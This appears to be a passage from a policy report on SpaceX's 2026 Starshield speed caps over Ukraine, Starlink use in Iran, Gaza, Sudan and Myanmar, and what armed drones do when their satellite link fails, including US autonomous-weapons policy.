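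The early reports of a full recovery were probably honest. Terminals that had stopped working on the move came back within a day or two, so service seemed fully restored to anyone driving a truck. Only units with fast drones would have noticed that the speed cap was still in place.

The cap was crippling for those units. Russia's basic propeller-driven Shahed attack drone flies at about 185 km/h. An interceptor that starts two kilometres behind one and flies at 250 km/h catches it in under two minutes. At 160 km/h it never catches up and falls another 25 kilometres behind every hour. The interceptor can still wait in the Shahed's path and meet it head-on, but the pilot gets only one brief chance. That chance is very small against Russia's jet-powered Geran-5, which can fly at up to 600 km/h, according to *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026).

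An interceptor drone that flies too fast also loses the link to its pilot. Ukraine reported drones stopping in mid-flight and falling, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. Other designs can keep flying without a link.

Nobody has published a count of the interceptions Ukraine missed. Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks between 13 and 24 October, according to a letter to Musk from the Democratic senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). That figure indicates the scale of the threat, but it doesn't measure how many people the cap killed, because many of those weapons would have got through anyway and Ukraine has other defences. The senators also cited reports that American diplomats and soldiers in Kyiv struggled to reach their shelters during raids. Congressional staff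 in Ukraine experienced the slowdown too.

### The November restrictions

The cap returned on 9 or 10 November. On 12 November an anonymous Ukrainian official told Ravid that 10% of missions had been restricted on the first day and 50% on the second, and that all were failing on the third. These figures come from that official alone, and the last probably covers only missions that needed to fly faster than the cap. Zelensky said the same day that the disruption affected the whole front line as well as occupied territory. Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington confirmed that the cap was 100 miles an hour and said that neither SpaceX nor the Pentagon had explained it.

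The timing again made Ukrainians suspicious. American and Russian negotiators had met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, and Trump's envoys saw Vladimir Putin at the Kremlin on 12 November. Senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that the United States might be using the cap as pressure in the talks, according to NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*.

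Katola quotes SpaceX's reply of 13 November, "There has been no change". The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Zelenskiy escalates criticism of SpaceX over speed caps* (2026) reports that Zelensky said the next day that SpaceX had blamed a technical issue and that he did not believe it. By then he was saying that the limit was 161 km/h and applied only in occupied areas. He objected to the political meaning as well as the military harm, because a service that works differently in occupied territory partly treats that land as no longer Ukrainian.

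SpaceX's two explanations can both be true if a fault caused the cap rather than a decision. But it would be odd for a fault to stop at the front line and take effect at exactly 100 miles an hour. The network may have stopped recognising Ukraine's terminals in those areas as Starshield and applied ordinary Starlink's limit, which is close to 100 miles an hour. A database error could have caused that, or somebody could have changed a setting, and SpaceX could tell which from its logs.

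Service only partly recovered. Zelensky told Bloomberg on 24 November that limits over occupied territory were still hampering air defence. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that on 2 December the cap over that territory was still keeping interceptors from catching jet-powered Shaheds.

### Who gave the order?

Anonymous sources have attributed the restrictions to both the White House and Musk. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message from inside the White House to slow Starshield. A senior Ukrainian official said that Kyiv had heard the same when it called Washington for an explanation. A senior American official said that "No such request was ever made by the president". That denial does not cover aides, and the White House did not respond when Reuters asked about them. But people familiar with the matter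 told CBS News that a decision by Musk had led to the restrictions (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). In the Telegraph's account, which combines the two, Musk urged Trump to restrict speeds (Murdoch, 2026, *Musk pushed Trump to slow Starlink in Ukraine*).

Musk seemed to settle the matter on 24 October by admitting that SpaceX had throttled service over drone strikes, as the headline of CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* put it. He has since said that he restricted only Starlink. The public statements still do not fit together:

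| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Who or what limited the service | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 14 October | The US military or the president, since the government owns and controls Starshield | Mukhina; The Straits Times |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | 20 October | SpaceX, which could act alone under its terms of service | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state | 21 October | SpaceX, which decides on access to Starlink | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
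| Elon Musk | 24 October | SpaceX, over drone strikes | CBS News |
| SpaceX | 13 November | Nobody, since nothing had changed | Katola |
| Volodymyr Zelensky | 14 November | Not a technical fault, whatever SpaceX said | The Straits Times |
| Elon Musk | By 2 December | SpaceX, but only for Starlink | Vivdych |

Some of the contradiction arises because the name Starshield covers two different arrangements. Musk's statement that the government owns and controls Starshield is reasonable for the satellites that SpaceX builds for the government. But Ukraine's service runs on SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, and the US government buys it under a contract, according to a letter to Musk from Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee (Himes, 2026).

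The distinction between Starlink and Starshield does not support Musk's later claim that he restricted only Starlink. Ordinary Starlink already had a cap of about 160 km/h on drones, and Starshield was meant to let them fly faster. If SpaceX had left Starshield alone, Ukraine's fast interceptors should have kept working, but Ukrainian officials repeatedly said they did not. The claim could still be literally true if a change to Starlink also affected Starshield because they share a network, but SpaceX has not publicly offered that explanation.

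SpaceX most likely had at least some discretion in imposing the October limit. Musk's admission and CBS News' sources support this, as do Hegseth and Rubio, although those two had an obvious interest in blaming the company. Reuters' account of a White House message is also credible, and it is consistent with this if Musk proposed the limit and the White House passed it on. For November, there is too little evidence to say whether anyone made a decision.

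Ukraine's air defence forces got no warning and still do not know whom to appeal to, whereas even the racing-results line in Chicago got eight days' warning and a court hearing. In practice, they appealed through publicity, and the October cap took eleven days to lift.

### What Congress has found out

Shaheen and the Republican Thom Tillis led a group of senators who asked the Pentagon's inspector general on 15 October to investigate, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026). The inspector general appears not to have announced an inquiry by early December. An inspector general can obtain the Pentagon's contracts and messages but has much less access to the White House, where the order originated, according to Reuters' sources.

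In their November letter, Shaheen and Coons told Musk to preserve all records about the service in Ukraine since 1 September, including contracts, network logs and messages with Trump. They also asked who had approved each restriction, when it took effect and on what authority. They set a deadline of 30 November for the answers and for written confirmation that SpaceX was keeping the records. There was no public sign of a reply by early December.

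Himes wrote on 20 November that his staff, too, had asked SpaceX for a briefing several times without getting a substantive response. He asked which areas of Ukraine had service and whether SpaceX was making "life-or-death decisions on its own initiative". All three letter-writers were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas on their own. But Himes had some leverage over funding, and he wrote that without satisfactory answers he would find it difficult to keep supporting funds for the satellites that SpaceX is developing for the government to own.

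### Contracts, government satellites and rivals

A better contract is the cheapest remedy. Himes says the current contract does not let SpaceX change the service unilaterally, while Hegseth suggested that the terms of service do. Outsiders cannot check either claim because the government has not published the full terms. A new contract should name the officials who can order a restriction and require them to give the order in writing. It should also require SpaceX to warn the military users first, except when an enemy has captured a terminal, and to keep logs that an outside auditor can read. Even an hour's warning would have let commanders postpone some of the missions they lost on 13 October.

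The main weakness of this remedy is that the American government is SpaceX's customer for Starshield, and Ukraine is only the user. If SpaceX breaks the contract, it is up to Washington to enforce it, and Washington has no reason to do so if the White House asked for the restriction. A direct contract with SpaceX would give Ukraine or a European government the right to sue, though any damages would come years later, too late to help in the fighting. Poland already pays for many of Ukraine's ordinary Starlink subscriptions, but those have the low speed limit.

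Government ownership would shift control from the company to the state. The Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites for missile warning, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has bought a constellation, according to The Straits Times. This protects the American military, at least if its own staff operate the satellites. If the government pays SpaceX to operate them, it still depends on the company's engineers and software. Ukraine would gain little in either case, because the American president would have even more direct control over its satellite link.

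The same objection applies to nationalising SpaceX, which Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon urged in June 2025 during a quarrel between Trump and Musk. Nationalisation would also face large legal obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. The Communications Act's emergency power over radio would allow temporary control at most. The government would have to pay compensation for a permanent takeover, and SpaceX valued itself and xAI at $1.25 trillion when they merged in February 2026. Nationalisation would also give the government SpaceX's AI computing business, which is unrelated to Ukraine's drones.

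The US Space Force is trying a less drastic option, the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve. Companies sign contracts in peacetime that commit them to give the military extra capacity in a crisis, much as US airlines agree to carry troops. The Space Force awarded the first pilot contracts in 2025 to four companies that track objects in orbit. A similar reserve for communications would fix the terms in advance and give the military a second supplier. It would help Ukraine only if the contracts covered allies and the second supplier's terminals were already on the drones when the first link failed.

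Europe's main existing alternative is OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat and has about 650 satellites, compared with more than 9,000 for Starlink. Germany has paid for OneWeb terminals in Ukraine, but in April 2025 there were fewer than 1,000 of them, compared with roughly 50,000 Starlink terminals. OneWeb terminals are also larger and more expensive, so they suit a headquarters better than a small interceptor. The European Union's network, IRIS², will have about 290 satellites and is due to be fully working around 2030. Amazon's Leo network may grow faster, but Amazon is also American, so the White House could pressure it too.

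OneWeb would also be subject to political control, because the French state is the largest shareholder in its owner, Eutelsat, and Britain holds a stake too. But Ukraine would lose both services only if France and Britain wanted the same restriction as the United States, which is a good reason to pay for two networks even if one is much worse. OneWeb could carry command traffic, leaving Starshield for the drones that need it.

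Fast interceptors will be the hardest to move off Starlink. Over land that Ukraine holds, they can use ground-based radio relays, which have no speed limit set in the United States. Over occupied territory, where the November cap remained in force, Ukraine cannot build relay towers, and Russia can easily shoot down relay drones.

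## Satellite internet in Iran, Gaza, Sudan and Myanmar

Ukraine's government invited Starlink in and could give SpaceX a list of which terminals to leave on. Both are rare in other conflicts. Iran bans the service, Sudan and Myanmar have never licensed it, and Israel decides who may use it in Gaza. Smugglers have carried tens of thousands of terminals across borders anyway, and SpaceX often cannot tell whether a clinic or a militia is using one.

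### Getting round Iran's shutdowns

One state company runs the gateway that carries most of Iran's international internet traffic, so the government can cut off the country at a single point. It did so twice in 2026. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates the first shutdown to 8–25 January, during mass protests, and the second to 1 March–26 May, after the United States and Israel attacked. The number of Iranian computers visible from abroad fell by about 98% in the first and 99% in the second.

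Networks announce to each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to. In the 2019 shutdown, Iran withdrew many of these announcements, a change outsiders could easily see. In 2026, it left more than 80% of its addresses announced but discarded the traffic at the gateway.

Starlink avoids the gateway. A terminal sends its signal to a satellite, which passes it to a ground station in another country, directly or through other satellites. To stop it, the Iranian government has to jam the signal or find the terminal.

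Civil rights organisations have helped smuggle about 50,000 satellite terminals into Iran since the 2022 protests, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). The US government secretly sent roughly 6,000 more after the January crackdown, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. SpaceX waived its fees for Iranian users that month. Lawfare observed that terminals began working the day after President Trump said he would talk to Elon Musk about restoring Iranians' internet access. Some must have been working earlier, because users were already complaining of interference.

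The best-known figure for that interference is that terminals in some areas lost 80% of their data packets. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* traces it to anonymous users who reported to Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a human rights organisation. Filterwatch, a project of the same group, reported losses of up to 40% in parts of Tehran, according to Euronews (2026). If losses are random and the terminal resends whatever is lost, each packet takes an average of 1.7 attempts at 40% loss and five at 80%. At 80% loss, a video call would fail, but a text message would probably get through.

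The jamming was also local. A user in western Iran told Reuters, in a story carried by Al-Monitor (2026), that people in border towns were largely unaffected, which fits reports of mobile jammers that can each cover only a limited area. InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026) reports that in October the head of Iran's National Cyberspace Centre called the operation against Starlink a complete success, but users' accounts contradict him.

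### How many Iranians stayed connected

Nobody has a reliable count of Starlink users in Iran. If ten people had shared each of the 50,000 terminals, half a million would have had some access, which is less than 1% of the population. Psiphon, which makes software for getting around censorship, had 18.4 million active Iranian users in January but detected only 1,500 connecting through Starlink while the government had cut nearly everything else. The number of Starlink users was certainly higher than 1,500, since they could already avoid Iran's censors without Psiphon.

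Even a few connections can matter if the people who have them send out news and video. The Space Review's *When Iran took the Internet hostage, Elon Musk held the keys* seems right to claim that Starlink kept the blackout from being complete, but neither caused the protests nor decided their outcome.

The State Department paid for the American terminals partly with money meant for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's traffic from censors, and let funding lapse for two of its five VPN suppliers in Iran. The official who had pressed for the terminals argued that VPNs are "useless when the internet is shut down". This is correct, and near-total shutdowns lasted more than 100 days in 2026. But about 30 million Iranians used American-funded VPNs during the 2022 protests, when the internet was restricted rather than off, and six thousand terminals cannot replace access on that scale.

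Users can also face six months to two years in prison for possessing a terminal, and possibly the death penalty if a court connects it to espionage or national security, according to Kanchwala's *Iran Calls Starlink A ‘Tool Of War’*.

### Did Iran's military use Starlink?

*Iran used SpaceX's Starlink to command its forces and oversee drone attacks* (Ma, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report of 28 November 2026 that Iran's forces had used Starlink against American troops. According to the Post's anonymous sources, SpaceX concluded this in early March. That summer the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, received a classified report that Iran had used the service to command its forces and oversee one-way attack drones after American bombing damaged its usual communications.

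SpaceX called the story "patently false" and said it had no evidence of Iranian military use, either from its own records or from the Pentagon, according to *SpaceX demands Washington Post retraction over Iran Starlink report* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Pentagon issued a narrower denial, saying only that it was not aware of such a report to Hegseth's office. Iran's foreign ministry called the terminals it had seized "lawful spoils" and would neither confirm nor deny using them for drones, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran calls seized Starlink gear 'lawful spoils'* (2026). Iran's intelligence ministry had claimed in March to have seized hundreds of terminals, InternetUA reported.

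Iran has confiscated satellite internet terminals, but there is no proof that its forces used them in attacks. Russia had already shown, however, that smuggled terminals can steer drones.

On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a base in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. Nothing public shows that the drone used Starlink. Within hours of the attack, according to the Post's sources, SpaceX began requiring identity checks for aircraft flying faster than 100 miles an hour, the speed at which Ukrainian drones would lose their links that autumn. The sources said that weeks later SpaceX also paused a programme that had let its authorised resellers supply other resellers. It did not shut off service across Iran, which would have disconnected the dissidents along with any soldiers.

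### Gaza and the question of whose permission counts

SpaceX waited for Israel's permission before activating Starlink in Gaza. Musk offered the service to aid organisations there in October 2023, and Israel objected that Hamas could take advantage of it, JNS reported. On 14 February 2024, Israel's communications ministry approved Starlink for one site, a field hospital in Rafah run by the United Arab Emirates. Israeli security forces would have to vet each additional unit, according to KTVZ. The hospital's connection went live in July, more than five months after the approval, according to DW's *Musk activates Starlink internet service in Gaza hospital*.

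The hospital could then hold video consultations with doctors elsewhere, the stated purpose of the link. The agreement changed very little for the other two million or so people in Gaza, but it met Israel's demand for control, because Israel approved every terminal and so knew where each one was supposed to be.

Iran's government had also refused permission, and SpaceX served Iranians anyway. The company says it obeys local law in every market "where Starlink is licensed to operate", which excludes Iran. International rules don't explain the difference either. In 2023, a board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, sided with Iran and asked the United States and Norway to have the terminals in Iran disabled. According to Supercluster, the reply was that smuggled dishes were a matter for Iranian border control and outside the ITU's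 scope. The ITU cannot force anyone to comply. Norway is involved because it registered frequencies for Starlink, and Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador over the dispute in October 2026, according to *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026), published by an exiled opposition group.

The US government's position helps explain SpaceX's decisions. SpaceX needs FCC licences to operate its satellites in the American market and must obey US sanctions. These bar most trade with Iran, but since 2022 the Treasury has broadly exempted services that help Iranians communicate. Washington wanted Starlink available in Iran, while in Gaza it backed Israel, which wanted the service restricted. Israel also controlled most of what entered Gaza, so it could have stopped Starlink dishes at the crossing points whatever SpaceX decided. A foreign government's ban on Starlink therefore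 seems most effective when Washington supports it or when SpaceX hopes to sell in that country.

### Sudan's shared terminals

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. Each has cut communications in areas the other holds. Techpoint Africa reports that a blackout in early 2024 disconnected more than 14 million people. It also cites sources who said the RSF had used Starlink since August 2023.

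Civilians in Sudan came to rely on Starlink too. Smugglers brought the kits in through Libya, South Sudan and Eritrea, a reseller told Agence France-Presse in a story on GPS Daily. Most families couldn't afford a kit, so they paid by the hour to use someone else's. An hour cost about $2.50, and up to $6 in some places, according to Global Voices' *Starlink in Sudan* (2024). One café owner south of Khartoum said a dish paid for itself in three days. With the banks barely working, many families needed these connections to receive money from relatives abroad.

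In 2024 SpaceX announced plans to end the unauthorised service. Analyst News reported that nearly 100 aid groups asked Musk not to, arguing that a cutoff would punish millions of civilians. In a statement published by the International Rescue Committee, 92 organisations said that satellite devices were the only way left to communicate in some areas. People in Darfur were still using the terminals in late 2025, so the cutoff either never took place or missed many of them.

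By then the RSF was deciding who could connect. Darfur24 reported that after the RSF captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025, its fighters searched homes and a hospital for Starlink equipment and took it. A displaced resident told the outlet that every RSF combat vehicle now had a terminal, though this is one man's account. A month later, the RSF banned civilians from using Starlink in the town of Al-Nuhud, and residents lost contact with their families, Darfur24 reported. In a camp for people who had fled El Fasher, some waited minutes to send a short voice message over a shared dish, according to Sudan Tribune (2026).

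SpaceX had no good option for cutting off the RSF. If it had disabled individual RSF terminals, the fighters could have taken working ones from the nearest café. Switching off a whole region would have stopped that but also disconnected the aid workers and everyone waiting for money.

### Myanmar's scam centres

Criminal groups on Myanmar's border with Thailand run large compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. In February 2025, Thailand cut off the internet connections it supplied across the border. The fraudsters used Starlink to get around the cutoff, as protesters in Iran had done to get around that country's blockade. Before the cutoff, Starlink carried too little traffic to register among Myanmar's internet providers, but it ranked first every day from 3 July to 1 October, according to Tuoi Tre News' *SpaceX cuts off 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar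 scam centers*.

In October Myanmar's military government raided KK Park, one of the biggest compounds, and displayed 30 captured terminals, although independent analysts had documented thousands there. SpaceX then announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 kits "in the vicinity of suspected 'scam centers'". The Sun Malaysia (2025) noted that the company did not say when. SpaceX is in a position to know how many terminals it disabled, but it did not say how many it left on.

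American institutions had begun to put pressure on SpaceX. Congress's Joint Economic Committee opened an inquiry that month into Starlink's role in scams against Americans, and in November the Justice Department used seizure warrants to have SpaceX disable particular terminals. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* describes the company's overall response as minimal. The warrants are a better model than the company's announcement because they name the equipment and need a judge's approval, which the Wire Act's disconnection letters did not need.

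It is unclear how much the shutdown disrupted the scams. More than 1,500 people crossed from the KK Park area into Thailand within days, but the raid explains that at least as well as the loss of internet access. Frontier Myanmar's *Starlink troopers* reported fears that shutdowns aimed at the compounds would also hit civilians and groups fighting the military government. SpaceX's phrase "in the vicinity" gives those fears some basis, because a terminal near a compound may belong to a neighbour.

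### Why a whitelist would not have worked

A terminal's location is fairly good evidence that it serves a scam compound, since a compound stays in one place and has dishes all over its roofs. A terminal's speed can show that it is mounted on a drone. Neither location nor speed distinguishes an RSF truck from an aid convoy, or a dissident's roof from an intelligence officer's. Checking customers' identities doesn't help much when the account holder lives abroad and a smuggler delivered the dish. The Post's sources considered it nearly impossible to keep ordinary terminals away from America's adversaries.

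A whitelist like Ukraine's would solve the technical problem, but users have to trust whoever keeps the list. An Iranian dissident cannot register with the Iranian government, and if a list held in Washington leaked, Iranian intelligence would know whom to arrest. In Sudan, the two obvious candidates to keep a list are both fighting in the war. A UN agency could reasonably register aid organisations' terminals, which would keep them working when SpaceX disables others nearby, but this would not help the café owner.

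Cloud companies have an easier version of this problem. They too may not know who the real customer behind a reseller is, but most businesses can give a cloud company their names without risking prison. The servers also stay in the provider's own building, so an armed group can't simply seize a disconnected customer's computing power.

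## Human control of armed drones when the link fails

When SpaceX disconnects a terminal on an armed drone, the drone's software determines whether the attack stops or continues with nobody able to call it off. SpaceX often won't know which of these will happen.

### From camera to operator to weapon

In a remotely piloted attack, the drone's camera films the ground, and an onboard computer compresses and transmits the video. The operator watches it, picks a target and steers towards it. The operator's commands travel back to the drone's flight controller and to the fuse that sets off the warhead. While the link works in both directions, the operator can change their mind until shortly before impact.

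A delay in the link first affects the decisions an operator makes just before impact. If video and commands together take two seconds, a drone flying at 160 km/h travels 89 metres before it responds to what the operator saw. The operator can still attack a building or a parked truck, but cannot react in time to a child who runs into view in those last two seconds. A weak link may also carry video so coarse that the operator can make out a truck but not the red cross on its side. Discussing Starshield, Olena Tregub, who heads a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, told the Associated Press that operators need clear live video to understand what is happening and make decisions (quoted in Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*).

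An abort order takes far less data than live video, so it can get through on a link too poor for pictures. But an operator who cannot see the target has little reason to send one.

When a drone has no link, people control it only through the decisions they made earlier about its target, route, time limit and response to losing contact.

### What a drone does after losing contact

Engineers have five basic options, which they can combine. A drone might circle for a minute, for example, and then fly home.

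| Behaviour | What the drone does | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back towards its launch point | It leads the enemy to its crew, or gets lost if jamming also blocks satellite navigation |
| Loiter | Circles and waits for the link to come back | It runs out of power or makes an easy target |
| Land or crash | Comes down where it is | A live warhead lands on whatever is below, or the enemy recovers it |
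| Continue to a chosen target | Follows the object, or flies to the coordinates, that an operator selected | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive, and the software may switch to a similar object |
| Search for a new target | Compares what its camera sees with the kinds of target its software can recognise | It attacks something that no person has looked at |

Returning to base suits expensive drones that fly many missions, but it can fail. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and a fighter jet shot it down before it could leave Afghan airspace. Small attack drones often lack the battery power to return.

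The risk of continuing an attack after the link fails depends on how long ago the operator made the decision. A drone flying at 160 km/h that loses its link 500 metres from the target arrives about 11 seconds later. A car driving at 50 km/h travels about 150 metres in that time, so the software has to track the car, but the scene will usually be much as the operator last saw it. After 20 minutes without contact, the scene may be completely different.

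### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which binds the US military but not Ukraine's forces or SpaceX. Its January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input.

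The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle would not pick new targets if its communications failed. The 2023 version omits that rule. The omission matters less than it might seem, because a weapon with any mode for choosing its own targets does not count as purely semi-autonomous. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this in urgent cases.

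Several broader provisions now apply to a lost link:

- The weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone without a link cannot get any input, so it has to stop.
- "Failure" includes jamming and degraded communications, a list of causes that Human Rights Watch (2023) noted was carried over from 2012. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, but the directive adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets".
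- Some autonomous weapons that defend bases and vehicles can skip the senior review if an operator supervises them and can intervene even after a failure. An interceptor that pressed on with its attack after losing contact would not clearly qualify.

The directive therefore does not require a drone to abort its attack when it loses its link. The drone may continue to the target its operator chose, provided it stays within its limits. A drone that searches for another target needs senior approval, but as War on the Rocks points out, the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

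The two can be hard to tell apart. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive lets an operator select a specific group of targets, which cannot be a general class or a model of tank. It does not say whether the drones may hunt down the group's former members one by one, which an operator could decide if the link were working.

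On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. By then, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons had made these definitions a public issue.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has taken a stricter position since 2021. It wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. For all others, it wants limits on where and how long they operate, and a person who can intervene and switch them off in time. Its definition covers weapons that select their own targets, so it probably excludes a drone that finishes an attack on a truck its operator picked. A drone that loses its link and then looks for another truck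 could hardly meet the ICRC's condition that a person be able to switch it off, but the Pentagon could approve it. The United Nations set 2026 as its target for a binding treaty, but Tan wrote in July that countries still disagreed even about what an autonomous weapon is.

### Jamming and onboard targeting in Ukraine

Jamming is often worst close to the target, where the defender has its equipment. Drones also lose contact when they descend behind trees and buildings. Ukrainian and foreign companies responded with software for the last stretch of the flight. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the drone then follows it without a signal. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such kits, which can track a moving target from up to a kilometre away.

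AI guidance reportedly makes drones much more likely to hit their targets. Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets with 30–50% of their small piloted drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. He predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80%. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised it from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of about seven. Neither estimate comes from a published trial, and hit rates don't measure how often the software hit the wrong thing.

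In most of these systems, a person still picks the target. Ukraine's security service said that when it attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes to targets the service had already designated. Russia may have automated target selection. That same month, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a captured Russian model, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using a computer module made by Nvidia. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS* also describes Russian drones that search for targets without satellite navigation. Both accounts come from Ukraine, which has reason to emphasize the threat, and neither establishes how often such drones attack without a person's approval.

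Jamming led both armies to adopt links that are harder to jam as well as more autonomy, sometimes on the same drone. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which carries clear video and leaves the operator in full control. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes cheap Russian drones that gained both a cable and target-acquisition equipment in 2025, then Starlink terminals that winter.

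Russia was already working on other ways to strike far behind the front when SpaceX cut off Russian users in February 2026. The institute lists three, all begun in late 2025, so the cutoff at most gave Russia another reason to continue. Two of them keep an operator involved: mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals, and motherships, which carry smaller drones closer to their targets. The third is longer-range glide bombs, which fly to coordinates that the crew sets before release, so nobody can redirect one if a bus drives into its path.

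### Whether the Starshield limits had the same effect

The supplier, rather than enemy jamming, slowed Ukraine's Starshield terminals in October and November, and developers mostly responded at first by looking for another link. The drone maker Wild Hornets reconsidered its plans for air-launched interceptors, according to *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine's Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors* (Vivdych, 2026). The company's spokesman pointed to interest in Eutelsat, which owns OneWeb. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Fire Point finds Starlink alternative for strikes inside Russia* reported on 30 October that another manufacturer, Fire Point, said it had found a way to hit distant targets without SpaceX's satellites.

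Some of the activity that followed the limits had begun before them. *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) reports that on 27 October the Ukrainian company HIMERA and Denmark's GomSpace announced a successful test of the first satellite for a Ukrainian communications network. SpaceX had launched it on 1 October, almost two weeks before the first slowdown. One Ukrainian drone battalion already had systems that did not rely on Starlink. It told Militarnyi, "We all knew that sooner or later this day would come" (*Restrictions on Starlink*, 2026).

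Other units kept the link, so their crews could still see the target and call off an attack, but they accepted worse results. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Altman in November that some strike drones were flying more slowly than they needed to over occupied territory, and that Russia was shooting down more of them as a result.

There is no clear public case so far of a developer adding autonomy because of the Starshield limits, but only a few weeks have passed, which is too little time to build and test new targeting software. A company that cannot buy a dependable link has more reason to design a drone that doesn't need one, and Altman (2026), in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*, found that every alternative to Starlink had "massive drawbacks".

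### Does cutting the link stop the weapon?

Suppose a satellite company disconnects 100 attack drones on their final approach. Of these, 60 are built to crash if they lose the link, and 40 to continue to their chosen targets. If operators would have called off one attack in twenty in each group, the cutoff prevents 57 attacks they wanted and three they would have cancelled. Two other attacks they would have cancelled go ahead because the operators can no longer stop them. If the army then replaces its drones with ones that all continue, the next cutoff of 100 drones prevents no attacks, and five that operators would have cancelled go ahead.

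The numbers are invented, but the October limits had some of both effects. They stopped some weapons, but those were interceptors aimed at Russian drones. The Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries, which the White House wanted to end, did not depend on Starshield. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that Starlink has never been available to Ukrainian forces over Russia. Long-range drones mostly fly there on preset routes. The limits therefore affected weapons that people were steering by live video, while many that flew with little supervision could still operate.

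A supplier could reduce the danger by refusing to connect a drone before take-off instead of disconnecting it in the air. It could also keep a narrow channel open for abort orders. Both would require the supplier to know more about the drones than SpaceX can learn from a terminal's speed and position. In June the White House barred companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). An operator can still lose the connection to a drone while its model keeps running.

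One largely correct reply is that drones were going to become more autonomous anyway. War on the Rocks argues that the United States needs autonomous weapons because it may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also appears to have proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command before Starshield slowed down, judging by the dates in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Enemy jamming happens every day and supplier cutoffs are rare, so SpaceX is at most a minor cause of the trend towards autonomy. But the trend makes cutoffs more dangerous, because each year a larger share of drones will be able to keep operating without a link.

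Backup links would help if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two links fails on one mission in ten. Both fail on one mission in a hundred if the failures are unrelated, but on at least one in twenty if half of each link's failures come from the same jammer beside the target. Two services from the same company have a similar weakness, since the company can end both with one decision. Neither jammers nor satellite companies can interrupt a fibre-optic link, but the cable cannot reach a target 200 km away. Ukraine's own satellites would be outside SpaceX's control once in orbit, though Ukrainian officials accept that these satellites won't come close to replacing SpaceX's network, Altman reports.

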